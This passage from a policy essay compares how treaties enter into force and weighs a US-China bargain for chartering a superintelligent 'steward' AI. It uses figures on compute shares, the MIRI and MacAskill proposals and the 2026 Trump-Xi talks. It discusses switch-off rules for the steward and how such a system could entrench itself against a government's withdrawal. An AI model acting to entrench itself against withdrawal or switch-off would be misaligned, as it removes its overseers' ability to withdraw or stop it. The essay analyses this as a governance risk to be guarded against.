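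Governments have mainly used four designs: a minimum number of ratifying states, a minimum number that must include certain named states, a fixed list of states that must all ratify, and a minimum number that must also account for a set share of the problem the treaty addresses.

| Design | Treaty | Ratifications needed | Adopted | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Rome Statute | 60 states | 17 July 1998 | 1 July 2002 | 3 years 11½ months |
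| Plain count | Mine Ban Treaty | 40 states | 18 September 1997 | 1 March 1999 | 1 year 5½ months |
| Named states plus a count | UN Charter | The five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories | 25 June 1945 | 24 October 1945 | 4 months |
| Named states plus a count | Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 18 states, including three of a named five | 23 October 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 9 months |
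| Named states plus a count | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | 12 June 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 1 year 8½ months |
| Closed list | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 listed states | 10 September 1996 | Not in force | Over 30 years so far |
| Count plus a share | Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 11 December 1997 | 16 February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
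| Count plus a share | Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 12 December 2015 | 4 November 2016 | 11 months |

The clause is only one cause of these differences. Governments ratified the UN Charter at the end of a world war, for instance, and many had to change their criminal law or constitutions before they could join the International Criminal Court.

### Counting states

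When a treaty takes effect after a set number of ratifications, each ratification counts equally. The fortieth ratification of the Mine Ban Treaty came from Burkina Faso in September 1998, and one from China would have counted for no more. This rule made both treaties hard to stop. The United States rejected the final text of each but could not delay its entry into force.

Counting every state's ratification equally is a weakness for the steward's duty to allocate computing power, because sixty states without a frontier data centre could bring the charter into force. Raising the number to 120 would delay the treaty without making the United States or China more likely to join.

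### Naming states

Article 110 of the UN Charter required the same five states to ratify the Charter that Article 108 requires to ratify amendments. Four of them had ratified by 20 October 1945, and the Charter took effect on 24 October, when the Soviet Union ratified. A treaty that requires the great powers to ratify can therefore start quickly, at least when they have already settled the main terms among themselves.

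A list of states that must ratify also shows which states the drafters were willing to start without. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's list left out France and China, although both had nuclear weapons, and neither joined until 1992. If the list had included them and they had still joined in 1992, the treaty would have started that year instead of in 1970.

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, used a looser rule. It required eighteen ratifications, including those of at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. None of these five could block it alone, and the agency could have started without either superpower. Both ratified in 1957, the Soviet Union in April and the United States in July.

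This flexibility depends on having several states to choose from. With only two leading states, the equivalent clause would require at least one of them to ratify. The steward might then start work with China's backing but no access to American data centres, or the reverse. The leading state that stayed out would see the steward as its rival's tool.

### The list that stopped the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, takes effect 180 days after 44 listed states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had wanted India, Israel and Pakistan to be bound first, and the reactor criterion covered all three without singling them out. It also covered Bangladesh, Peru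 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which nobody expected to test a bomb.

India blocked the text in Geneva, where the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus. One of India's main objections was to this clause, which India called unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, according to *History of the Treaty*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Australia then took an identical draft to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. The change of forum removed India's veto over adoption but not its veto over entry into force, because the treaty still required India's ratification.

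In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to the treaty organisation's notice *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). But nine of the 44 states that must ratify are still missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, leaving the treaty further from taking effect. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports a warning from the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, that any new test could lead other states to test in return.

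The test ban would have been in force by October 2000 if it had needed only sixty ratifications from any states, as the Rome Statute did. Chile's ratification on 12 July 2000 was the sixtieth, going by the dates in the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The treaty would then have bound Britain, France and Russia, but not the United States or China. The October date is a rough guide, since some governments might have hesitated to ratify a treaty that would bind them without the United States. But to leave the treaty, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and state its reasons, whereas in 2023 it only had to revoke its ratification.

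The test ban has still had some effect. A Preparatory Commission has existed since November 1996, and its monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. The signatories of a charter could set up a similar commission to test the steward's software and prepare its data centres, but the steward would have no authority to give orders until the charter was in force.

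### Measuring shares

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits for industrialised states. It could start only once it was ratified by states that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Blocking it therefore took more than 45 per cent, so neither the United States, with 36.1 per cent, nor Russia, with 17.4 per cent, could do so alone.

That changed when President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. The remaining states had 63.9 per cent, but only 46.5 per cent without Russia, which gave Russia a veto that nobody had planned. In exchange for its consent, Russia got the European Union's agreement in May 2004 to terms for Russian membership of the World Trade Organization. Vladimir Putin said at the time that this would help the protocol's chances in Moscow. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect ninety days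 later without the United States.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 could take effect only after at least 55 parties, together producing at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. China produced about 20 per cent and the United States about 18 per cent, so the two together could not have blocked it, but without them nearly every other large emitter would have had to join. Both joined on 3 September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. Joining was easier because each government sets its own emissions target and no institution can order it to do more.

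A treaty has to meet its entry-into-force threshold only once. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force throughout. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty generally does not end merely because it has lost some of the parties it needed to start. A charter could therefore take effect when its members held most of the world's chips and remain in force when they held very few. To guard against this, the drafters could include a clause suspending the steward's powers whenever the members' share fell below the original threshold.

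### An illustration: sixty states and 80 per cent of capacity

Suppose that a steward treaty takes effect once 60 states that together hold 80 per cent of the world's frontier computing capacity have ratified it. No government has proposed such a clause. The research group Epoch AI has used customs records and data on Chinese production to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. These figures cover AI chips in general, so they only approximate frontier capacity.

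A state can block the treaty alone if its share is larger than 100 per cent minus the threshold. At a threshold of 80 per cent it needs more than 20 per cent, and at a threshold of 50 per cent it needs more than 50 per cent.

| Who stays out | Share of capacity left | Enough for 80%? | Enough for 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28% | No | No |
| China | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| United States and China | 18% | No | No |
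| China and other states holding 11% | 79% | No | Yes |

At a threshold of 80 per cent, the United States could block the treaty alone, but China would need partners that held more than 10 per cent between them. Europe would not be enough on its own, since Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the European share at around 5 per cent.

If the threshold were lowered to 50 per cent, China could no longer block the treaty with the help of partners, but the United States would keep its veto. The United States and 59 states with no AI chips could start the steward even if China and every other state with chips refused. The United States would lose its veto only at a threshold of 28 per cent or less, and a steward that could start with so small a share would have the same weakness as one founded on a plain count of states.

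The drafters would have to set the threshold above 90 per cent to give China a veto. The rest of the world, acting as a group, could then also block the treaty, and a small error in the estimates could change whether the treaty was in force. If the aim is to bind both leading states, it is simpler and safer to name them as states that must ratify.

#### Whose chips count

Computing power is easier to count than most things that matter in AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals to restrict advanced AI, cites the common argument that rules should be based on computing power because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can detect, withhold and count them. But estimates of each country's share of computing power depend heavily on the method.

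The ratification threshold that would give China a veto depends on how its share is measured. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18 per cent by number of chips, but many of these are less powerful models. China would therefore have a veto only if the threshold were above about 95 per cent of computing power owned, or about 82 per cent of chips, and would not have one at 80 per cent on either measure.

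Limiting the count to the largest sites would probably reduce China's share further. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that only three of the sixty largest AI data centres are in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

The United States could also block a threshold of 50 or 80 per cent if computing power were counted by owner instead of location, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The choice of measure matters more to smaller states that host American-owned data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because customers abroad can rent it through the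 cloud.

The drafters would also have to choose a date for measuring each state's share. The Kyoto Protocol used emissions from 1990, and the Paris Agreement used the latest figures that governments had reported by the day of adoption. A fixed date prevents a government from gaining a veto by adding computing power during ratification, but the figures may soon be out of date. 何 reports that the United States acquired 78 per cent of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, while Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise to around 15 per cent by 2031.

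The drafters also cannot simply ask governments for their figures, as climate negotiators did. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Beijing might not want to declare chips whose sale to China broke American law, even if declaring them would increase its influence over the treaty.

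### Every guarantee is a veto

A clause can guarantee that a state is bound from the first day only by making the treaty's start depend on that state's ratification. This gives the state a veto over the treaty's start, whether the clause names the state or sets a threshold that cannot be met without it. Drafters can reduce the number of states with a veto, but any clause that guarantees China's membership from the first day also lets China block the treaty from starting.

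A clause naming the United States and China shares this defect with Article 108, but the veto ends sooner. Once both have ratified and the treaty has started, neither can use the clause again, whereas under Article 108 any permanent member can block every later amendment. The drafters could easily lose this advantage by adopting a strict amendment rule. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows changes to its main text only if every party accepts them. If a charter copied this rule, any member could block changes to the steward's powers.

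A treaty can soften a strict ratification clause by letting states waive it for themselves. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, was to take effect only after every state in the region had joined and outside powers had accepted related agreements. But any state that ratified could waive these conditions for itself. The treaty came into force in April 1969 among the states that had waived them. Brazil ratified without waiving them and was not bound until 1994.

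A charter could let its members waive the missing ratifications after, say, three years. A leading state holding out for concessions would then know it could not block the treaty forever. But if the members used the waiver, the steward would start without that state and the guarantee would be gone. A narrower waiver could cover only river disputes, so that the steward's power over chips would still require both leading states to ratify.

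### Are two vetoes easier than five?

Supporters of a standalone treaty can accept all this and still prefer a treaty to amending the UN Charter. They can argue that if any states must have a veto, it should be those that could build or block a superintelligence, and that getting two governments to ratify is easier than getting five to.

The argument is sound, but its importance depends on what Russia, France and Britain would do after the United States and China had agreed. Suppose, with invented odds, that each would then have an 80 per cent chance of accepting, independently of the others. All three would accept about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), so dropping their vetoes would nearly double the treaty's chances. If each had a 95 per cent chance, all three would accept 86 per cent of the time, and dropping their vetoes would help much less. In both cases, Washington and Beijing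 must still accept the same text, which is the hardest part.

Keeping the list to two would also be difficult. The test ban's list was also based on capability, and it ended up with 44 states. Countries that don't train the largest models could still block a superintelligence. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they use, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Adding these three would bring the list to five, as many as in Article 108, and Beijing would object to Taiwan being listed as a state. Leaving them off would be reasonable if the United States could get these allies to cooperate, but a steward that depended on their cooperation would have less secure access to chips than its charter suggested.

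Capability also changes faster than treaties do, and a list based on computing power in 2026 could be out of date within a decade. Scholefield and colleagues note that improvements in algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a given model, so a country with a small share today might later be able to build a dangerous system. The entry-into-force clause would not need updating, because it has no further effect once the treaty starts. The rules on voting and amendment continue to apply, so the drafters should keep the list out of them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shows how easily drafters can reuse an old list. It could have given the seats on its proposed agency's council to any states, but it reserves five of the fifteen for the permanent members of the Security Council.

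## A prior bargain between the United States and China

A steward would have little to govern unless the United States and China both accepted it, so some people would have those two governments settle the terms first, in a great-power bargain. The argument for doing so runs like this:

1. Only the United States and China could build a superintelligence soon, or stop one, so no charter can work without their consent.
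2. Two governments can agree faster than 193.
3. Once the two have agreed, the rest will join, because the two control what the rest need.

### Who could build or stop a superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement between Washington and Beijing to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with today's frontier, probably within a couple of years.

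On these estimates, both countries are necessary for now, but together they are not enough for long. The United States is necessary because it has most of the world's computing power. American allies together might match China's much smaller stock of chips, but China is still necessary because its laboratories are only months behind and those allies could not make them stop.

The claim holds for computing power but not for the steward's duties over weapons and rivers. Even where American and Chinese consent is indispensable, the two countries could give it at a UN conference, as other states would. The case for letting them negotiate first depends on whether they would reach agreement faster than a conference and whether other states would accept the result.

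### Eleven days in Moscow

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best evidence that a few governments can move fast. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since October 1958 but had stalled over inspections. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept two or three visits a year, while the United States wanted at least seven.

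On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a nuclear test ban that excluded underground tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space without entering the other's territory, so this narrower ban didn't require inspectors. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, worked from a draft that the United States and Britain had proposed the previous August, and initialled a treaty on 25 July. It took effect on 10 October, 87 days after the talks opened.

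Those eleven days followed nearly five years of failure and the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both sides. The resulting treaty left out the most important part, a ban on underground testing. Both superpowers kept testing underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

A quick bargain over a steward would probably leave out whatever the two governments found hardest to agree on, which is likely to be inspecting each other's data centres. The test ban did not need inspectors because instruments could detect tests from a distance. Without inspections, however, a steward could hardly allocate computing power that one side was hiding.

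### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed something closer to a steward's charter. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the country on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June. An International Atomic Development Authority would have owned or managed all potentially dangerous nuclear activity in the world, beginning with the uranium mines. It would have taken over decisions that governments had always made for themselves, although people, not a superintelligent steward, would have run it.

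The plan failed over the veto and the order of disarmament. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union usually lost votes at the UN and would not give up the veto, its main protection there. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it would dispose of them only when the new controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a convention that would require every country to destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the convention taking effect, with the controls to be worked out separately.

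The Commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Better drafting might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and may never have meant to stop it.

A steward would again raise the question of who gives up what first. Suppose the United States has 72 units of computing power and China has 10, based on Epoch AI's estimates, and both governments place their chips under the steward's control in stages. If each hands over a tenth of its stock at a time, the United States gives up 7.2 units at every stage and China gives up one, so the United States has far more at risk if the plan collapses halfway. If both hand over equal amounts, China has nothing left after giving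 up 10 units, while the United States still has 62. The United States could see the first schedule as a trap, and China could see the second as one.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way talks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026), they agreed on general language about nuclear risks, oil and UN reform, but on no specific steps for carrying it out. Two or three governments can act very quickly once they want the same thing, but until then, limiting talks to a small group does not seem to help much.

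### Would other governments follow?

More than a hundred states signed the test ban within months, but most of them had no tests to give up. France and China, which planned to test, refused to sign and have never joined. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help restrain China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev was not interested. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by Washington and Beijing could bring in other AI developers or suppress their work, but that requires the two to act together against a third country, which the Soviet Union would not do with the United States in 1963.

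The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a fuller test, because its purpose was to bind other states. Washington and Moscow published rival drafts in August and September 1965. They argued mainly over whether American allies, above all West Germany, might share control of American nuclear weapons. After settling that, they presented separate but identical drafts to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva on 24 August 1967. Both drafts left the article on inspection blank because the two governments had not yet agreed on it.

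The other governments helped shape this text. Mexico pressed for a stronger right to peaceful nuclear technology and for a duty to negotiate disarmament, which the superpowers had mentioned only in the preamble. Italy and West Germany objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the final text had an initial term of 25 years. The General Assembly made further changes before it endorsed the treaty in June 1968, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions.

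These governments could bargain because the treaty was pointless without them. A promise not to acquire nuclear weapons matters only if it comes from a state that might otherwise acquire them. By the same logic, any country whose laboratories a steward had to inspect would have real influence. Such a country would have much less influence over computing power, because the two leading states hold most of it.

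Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but France and China did so only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and they built nuclear weapons. Much as with the test ban, governments followed when they had to give up little, and the ones that most wanted the weapon stayed out for decades or for good. If another developer could reach the frontier in a couple of years, 22 years would be far too long to wait for the holdouts.

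Washington and Beijing could offer more than the superpowers could in 1968, when the superpowers had no monopoly on uranium. A country without access to American or Chinese chips and models would fall behind in most fields at once. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding members with security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions on some non-members. That would probably persuade most governments, but the few that thought they could build a superintelligence themselves would have the most reason to resist.

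### Designs for a bargain

#### The MIRI draft

MIRI's draft agreement would forbid a superintelligent steward. MIRI's *Summary* of the text lists fifteen articles, and the first bars members from developing or deploying superintelligence. The ban would last until people could build one safely, which MIRI thinks might take decades. The draft is still useful here because it shows in detail how two rivals might run something together.

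An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consensus. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect data centres and monitor training runs. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Members would have to report runs above 10^22 and get approval for them from American and Chinese inspectors on site. They would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, into a monitored facility.

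Other countries would join later, and the Council might admit some of them, though the *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues defend the small membership by arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve changes.

The Council decides whether a country has broken the agreement, and because this requires unanimity between two members, either could block a finding against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own intelligence operations to check on the other. It also authorises members to act against anyone whom credible evidence shows to be developing superintelligence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks.

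A charter that borrowed this council would need a rule for when its two members disagree about the steward. If both must agree to switch it off, the country that benefits from its decisions can keep it running. It would be much safer to require both to agree every month to leave it on, since either could then end it, though each government could also threaten to stop the steward whenever it lost a decision. It might help to adapt another of MIRI's clauses, which lets the head of the technical body tighten key limits in an emergency for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. A charter could give a human official the same power to suspend the steward.

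MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. In the first stage, the two countries would promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would start tracking their chips. Later they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits that each could verify.

#### "AI 2040: Plan A" and a new Baruch plan

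"AI 2040: Plan A", from the AI Futures Project, also relies on an agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow AI down. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used the label "Plan A" in October 2025 for a scenario in which governments have enough will to make a strong international agreement and gain perhaps ten years for safety work. Like MIRI, he treats delay as time to solve the technical problem. Such a bargain could come before a steward and might give people a chance to test one, but it would not give an AI any authority.

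Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian campaigner, named his Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI after the 1946 proposal. He wants Trump and Xi to sponsor an equally ambitious treaty, and he tries to reach Trump through people Trump listens to. His campaign wants governments to draft the treaty at a convention similar to the one that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. People would control the resulting institutions, so this plan too would restrict AI rather than give an AI power.

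The name is an odd choice because Baruch's plan failed, but the 1946 plan is a rare case of a leading state offering to give up a monopoly on a decisive technology. Guerreschi's route would involve more governments in the drafting than MIRI's, which would also make it slower.

#### MacAskill's choice of partners

William MacAskill would have the United States start with partners other than China. His plan, written for Forethought, proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). China could join later as an ordinary member. Members would allow no other large training runs without the project's approval.

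Votes would follow each member's share of the equity.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to later members and to companies, which get no votes | 23% |

Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or which constraints to put on its values, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67 per cent of the votes, just above two-thirds. If united, they could pass a major decision even if China bought the whole 23 per cent and every country with a part of the reserved 10 per cent sided with it. Any four of the nine founders could block a major decision, whatever their shares.

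MacAskill prefers democracies because he thinks they are more likely to govern superintelligence with reflection and compromise, and because a coalition of them is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country. He doubts that Washington would accept less than a majority. Every founder would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, although he concedes that the United States may not accept that either.

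Measured in chips, this group is comparable to the American-Chinese pair as a foundation for a steward. The United States and its eight partners have at least 72 per cent of the computing power, while the United States and China have about 82 per cent. The group's weakness is that China, which has capable laboratories, would have to choose between permanent minority status and racing the project. If it raced, the project would cut it out of all AI-related trade. MacAskill recognizes this danger and would pay outsiders a share of the profits to discourage theft, sabotage and racing. These payments seem unlikely to satisfy China, though they might satisfy a country such as Brazil.

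| Design | Who would decide | What it would do with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The United States and China, unanimously | Ban superintelligence until it is safe |
| "AI 2040: Plan A" | Washington and Beijing in the leading part | Slow development down |
| Guerreschi's campaign | A treaty body, with Trump and Xi as sponsors | Restrict it under human control |
| MacAskill's project | Nine founders, with 52% for Washington | Build it under human control |

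None of the four would charter a steward. The only example of two superpowers handing authority to a machine is the fictional treaty AI in "AI 2027".

### Where the talks stand

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement and described the two countries as "leading AI powers" that need to improve AI governance together.

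#### Washington, September

Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting of officials as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. The Biden administration had held one in Geneva in May 2024. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), in Fortune, reported that the officials had met by the time Xi was in Washington. Trump was meanwhile rejecting guardrails in public, saying on 24 September that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

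Late the next evening, the White House announced two new arrangements in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own list the following day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI as the seventh item. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which differs slightly.

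| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, so the Super Intelligence Dialogue covers much more than superintelligence in the sense used here. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text never uses it.

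In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that some people compare the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but that nobody has said which incidents would call for using it or what each side would have to tell the other. American and Soviet diplomats signed a memorandum to create the original hotline in June 1963, less than a month before the test ban talks, and its annex specified the teleprinters and the cable's route. Neither the United States nor China has published anything similar for AI.

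MIRI's sequence puts a channel between officials in the second stage. The first stage, a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, is not on the Chinese list. However, according to China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

#### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they both favored at least minimum guardrails on AI but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

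The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on CNBC. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement goes further than a November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which kept humans in control only of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

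Under Bessent's version, a steward could still tell a government to close a weapons laboratory but could not bomb it on its own authority.

At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi asked for cooperation to keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) both present this as a difference of approach. Because Trump is willing to discuss guardrails with China, a bilateral bargain is slightly more open as a route to a charter than the UN or a treaty conference. But the bargain would eventually have to become a global rule, and his opposition to such rules could then be an obstacle.

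Xi's position is no more compatible with a steward than Burnham's demand that humans always keep control. The two governments' dealings over chips are also a bad sign for a steward. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. A steward that allocated computing power would take those decisions away from the Commerce Department.

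#### What the outcomes are in law

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Even an informal document can qualify. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting, a single document signed by the foreign ministers of both Qatar and Bahrain, were a binding agreement, although one of the ministers said he had never intended to make one.

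Washington and Beijing have published no common text on AI. They announced the September outcomes separately, and the Chinese announcement uses the cautious phrase "deliverables and understandings". The November outcomes are known from what Trump and Bessent told television interviewers. Both sets of outcomes are best described as political commitments, which neither country has to ratify. Breaking one might embarrass a government, but the other government could not claim a breach of treaty.

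Separate announcements also let each government describe a different deal. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Liu (2026) compared the two accounts of the May summit and concluded that both sides claimed stability but meant different things by it. Such ambiguity can be useful in diplomacy, but it would be dangerous in a charter because the steward would have to act on one reading or the other.

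### Objections to a bargain between two

#### Two states would rule the rest

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. Under this route, they would receive a finished text from two governments they did not elect, and China's government was not freely elected by its own citizens either.

Supporters reply that the alternative may be worse for those people. If the two countries race, everyone else will live under whatever the winner builds, also without a say in it. Supporters can add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed a good deal after the superpowers published their draft. This reply works well for an agreement to hold back, like MIRI's, under which other countries would mostly go without something they do not yet have. It works less well for a steward that would give those countries orders. The concessions of 1968 were also limited. The nuclear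 powers accepted a duty to negotiate about disarmament, but more than fifty years later they all still have their weapons.

The two governments could meet part of the objection by leaving some matters to a wider conference. For example, they might settle who hosts the steward and how to switch it off, and let the conference write the rules on weapons and rivers. Mexico and Italy won their changes partly because the United States and the Soviet Union had left gaps in their draft.

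#### It would have no legal effect on anyone else

The French government and French companies would not have to obey a steward that France had not accepted. The founders could pressure countries to join by selling chips only to those that did. They could also take their bargain to the Security Council. In 2004 the five permanent members worked on a text for months before showing it to the rest of the Council. The Council adopted it as Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The United States and China would need Russia, France and Britain not to veto their resolution, which would have to stay within the Council's mandate over peace and security.

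A government can also bind itself without joining a treaty. France never signed the test ban, but in 1974 its president and ministers said publicly that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand had taken France to the International Court of Justice, and the judges held that these statements were legally binding. A country that distrusted the steward might likewise publicly promise to open its laboratories to inspection while refusing everything else.

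#### A new leader could undo it

The United States has often left agreements that an earlier president made. In 2018, Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was a political commitment with no notice period. Formal treaties have not been much safer. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Moscow by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew from it thirty years later on six months' notice. A sitting president can also change his own position. Trump wanted no movement on AI guardrails in September but favoured minimum ones in November, and he could as easily go back.

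A bilateral treaty is also fragile because, under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious breach by one party entitles the other to end the whole agreement. A party looking for a way out may need only to accuse the other of such a breach. In a treaty among 150 parties, the other 149 would remain bound to each other if one cheated.

However, no party has left the Partial Test Ban Treaty in more than sixty years, despite a dozen changes of US president and the collapse of the Soviet Union. That treaty required little of its founders, who could keep testing underground. The drafters of a steward's charter could not count on the same loyalty, because the charter would require much more of its members. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal and lets the remaining members take steps to ensure that the departing state cannot build a superintelligence, which would be hard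 to do if that state were the United States.

The steward might make reversal difficult. Once it controlled most of the chips, a new president who wanted to leave might find that the United States had too few to act independently. Supporters could count this as an answer to the objection, but voters who had just elected that president to get out would see it as proof that the objection was right, though about the wrong party.

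### Quick if both want it

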